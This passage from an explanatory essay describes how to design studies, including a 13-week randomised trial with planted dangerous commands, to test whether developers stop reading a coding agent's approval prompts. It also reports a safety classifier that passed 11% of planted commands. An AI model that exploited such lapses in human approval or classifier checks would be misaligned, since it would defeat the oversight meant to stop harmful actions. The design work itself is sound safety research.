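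A causal estimate requires stronger assumptions, and it helps to write them down as a trial. In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, Hernán and Robins (2016) recommend that researchers specify the randomised trial they would run if they could, then imitate it with existing records. The protocol states who is eligible, which courses of action are compared, how people are assigned to them, when follow-up starts and ends, the outcome, the effect to be estimated, and the analysis plan.

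For GitHub reviewers, the trial might take people about to review their first agent pull request and compare reviewing at least five a week for eight weeks with reviewing at most one a week. The outcome might be how often, in week nine, they approve code that the project later reverts. Reviewers in the records weren't randomly assigned to these workloads, so researchers would adjust for whatever makes some people review more, such as their project and backlog. If the backlog depends on earlier reviews, they would use weights like those of a marginal structural model.

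Writing the protocol exposes some common mistakes. Hernán and Robins say that eligibility can't depend on what happens after the start. Yu and colleagues' requirement of at least 10 reviews breaks this condition, because nobody knows at a person's first review whether that person will do nine more.

Starting a study with people who are already experienced is also risky. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of women already using hormone therapy with non-users, which suggested that the therapy protected against heart disease. A randomised trial later found that it raised the risk, and so did a reanalysis of the original data that compared women just starting the therapy with women who weren't. The first comparison was misleading because women harmed early on were less likely to be among the current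 users. A study of long-standing users of an agent could be biased in the same way if people who had problems early on have already stopped using it.

A subtler mistake is to sort people by what they do later. If researchers label everyone who eventually reaches 750 sessions a "heavy user" from the first day, anyone who quits after a disaster at session 30 counts as a light user. Heavy use will then look safe at the start because of how the groups were defined. Hansford and colleagues describe a way to avoid this. Researchers enter a copy of each person in every group that their behaviour still fits, remove a copy when the person's behaviour stops fitting that group, and give more weight to similar people who remain.

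Comparisons of people who choose different settings need the same care. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise adopters, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but they may have been more productive before they turned it on. An emulated trial would start on the day each person switched and compare them with people who had been equally productive until then but did not switch.

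None of this supplies missing information. Vart (2026) points out in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* that observational data can't reproduce random assignment or blinding. Unrecorded deadlines, for example, could still bias the estimate. The GitHub data are also sparse. Yu and colleagues found that only 26 of the 728 people who reviewed both agent and human pull requests had enough agent reviews in both the earlier and later periods for a within-person comparison by date.

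Researchers can at least look for signs of confounding. Hernán and Robins suggest also emulating the reverse trial, in which people who already follow a course of action either stop or continue. If people who start reviewing agents' code and people who stop both seem to become less careful, something is wrong with at least one comparison. Researchers can also track an outcome that habituation can't affect, such as the share of pull requests that fail an automatic test before anyone reviews them. If the pull requests assigned to heavy reviewers increasingly pass, those reviewers are probably getting better or easier code.

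### A protocol for a coding agent

A company could combine several of these designs in one 13-week trial. It would recruit developers who have never used a coding agent, because people habituate fastest at the beginning. It would randomly assign them to groups that receive different numbers of prompts, then randomly select half of each group to stay on the version of the agent they started with. It would tell everyone the same figure for how often the agent makes mistakes.

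| Weeks | Prompts per working day | Planted commands | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 100 in one group, 5 in the other | None | Create different amounts of exposure |
| 9–10 | 25 for everyone | 5 per person | Compare the groups at equal workload |
| 11 | None for a random half, 25 for the rest | None | Pause |
| 12–13 | 25 for everyone | 5 per person | Test whether attention recovers |

By the end of week 8, one group has seen 4,000 approval prompts and the other 200. To keep the risk equal, both groups work in the same sandbox, and a classifier checks every command whether or not a person has approved it. The software chooses at random which commands need approval, so both groups are asked about the same mix of commands.

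The planted commands appear at random prompt numbers in weeks 9 and 10. If the 4,000-prompt group blocks fewer of them, neither workload nor date can explain the difference. If the same difference appears among people using the frozen version, updates don't explain it either. Including harmless commands that look alarming would show how often people block commands unnecessarily.

The pause tests for recovery, which would point to habituation rather than calibration. During that week, the affected half keeps using the agent in the sandbox so that they stay familiar with how it behaves.

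The company also has to follow people who stop using the agent. It could pay them to attend a test session in weeks 9 and 10 with the same prompts and planted commands, and count them in the group the lottery assigned them to. If a quarter of each group is missing, the worst-case bounds on the difference between the groups are 50 points apart. That gap shrinks to 10 points if four out of five of the missing people attend the paid sessions.

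The most likely problem is that attention has already reached its lowest level after 200 prompts. Both groups would then perform equally badly, and the trial would seem to show that repetition does no harm. A third group that sees no prompts until week 9 would guard against this, though its members would also lack every other kind of experience with prompts.

### How many people

For two groups with block rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual formula for 80% power at the 5% significance level is

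$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, the size of the drop among Anthropic's testers, takes about 103 independent planted errors per group. Detecting a fall from 17% to 12% takes about 774, because the difference is less than half as large and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of errors needed.

"Independent" means that each planted error goes to a different person. Five planted errors shown to one developer are less informative than five shown to five developers, because a careless person tends to miss several. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two results from the same person, and each person gets $m$ planted errors, the required number of errors grows by a factor of

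$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The airport data imply a correlation of only about 0.02. Agent users may vary more than trained screeners, so the table assumes 0.2. It shows how many people a study needs to detect a fall from 17% to 12%:

| Planted errors | People needed |
|---|---|
| 1 each, two separate groups | 1,548 |
| 5 each, two separate groups | 558 |
| 10 each, two separate groups | 434 |
| 10 each, with 5 under each of two conditions | 124 |

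Raising the number of planted errors from 5 to 10 reduces the required sample size surprisingly little. Even with unlimited planted errors, the study would need about 155 people per group to average over differences between people.

The last row is much smaller because everyone experiences both conditions, so differences between people cancel out. But this works only for conditions that people can switch between, such as two prompt designs. It can't be used to compare the 4,000-prompt group with the 200-prompt group, because nobody can be in both.

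Subtracting each person's early result from their late one can make the comparison between groups less precise. If each person gets one planted error early and one late, and the two results have a correlation of 0.2, subtraction adds the noise of the early result, and the study needs 60% more people than if it compared the late results alone. When random assignment has already made the groups similar, it is better to compare the late results directly or adjust for the early ones in a regression.

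The protocol uses 5 planted errors per person, so it needs 558 people in weeks 9 and 10. If a quarter drop out and don't return for a test session, the company has to recruit 744. The same 744 can also test the effect of freezing the agent, because each person belongs to one group in each lottery. To detect a difference of the same size in whether repetition does more harm with the updated agent than with the frozen one, the company would need about four times as many people.

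The trial has less power to detect the effect of the pause. Only the 279 people who had many prompts have much attention to recover, and half of them pause. With two groups of 140, the smallest rise the trial could detect is from 12% to about 19%, which is larger than the whole loss it is designed to detect. Detecting a full recovery to 17% would take twice as many people, or somewhat fewer if the analysis adjusts for each person's results in weeks 9 and 10.

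### Cost, consent and safety

Hohnhold and colleagues describe long-term studies as expensive and slow even at Google, where each usually took about three months of treatment. In this trial, 372 developers would each answer 4,000 prompts in the first eight weeks. At 5 seconds per prompt, that is about 2,100 hours of paid time in total. Developers with the frozen version would also go without any better model released in those three months.

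Participants have to agree to some deception without knowing exactly when it will happen. A company could tell its developers that some events in the trial will be simulated, and explain the rest afterwards. The warning will probably make everyone more careful, but it should affect both groups, so the comparison remains fair. Employees may find it hard to refuse an employer, so the company should let them withdraw without giving a reason and should keep their individual scores from their managers.

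The planted commands are safe because the software never runs them. Real dangerous commands are a greater concern, since the trial deliberately creates conditions in which people may stop reading. The classifier can't be the only protection, because it allowed 11% of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. The sandbox should have no access to customer data or live systems, and the trial should stop if real harmful actions exceed a preset limit. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and a trial could forbid those actions for everyone.

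The company should keep installing security fixes in the software around the frozen model, and move everyone to the new model if the frozen one turns out to have a serious flaw. Moving everyone would end the comparison between versions early, but researchers could still compare people who had seen many prompts with people who had seen few.
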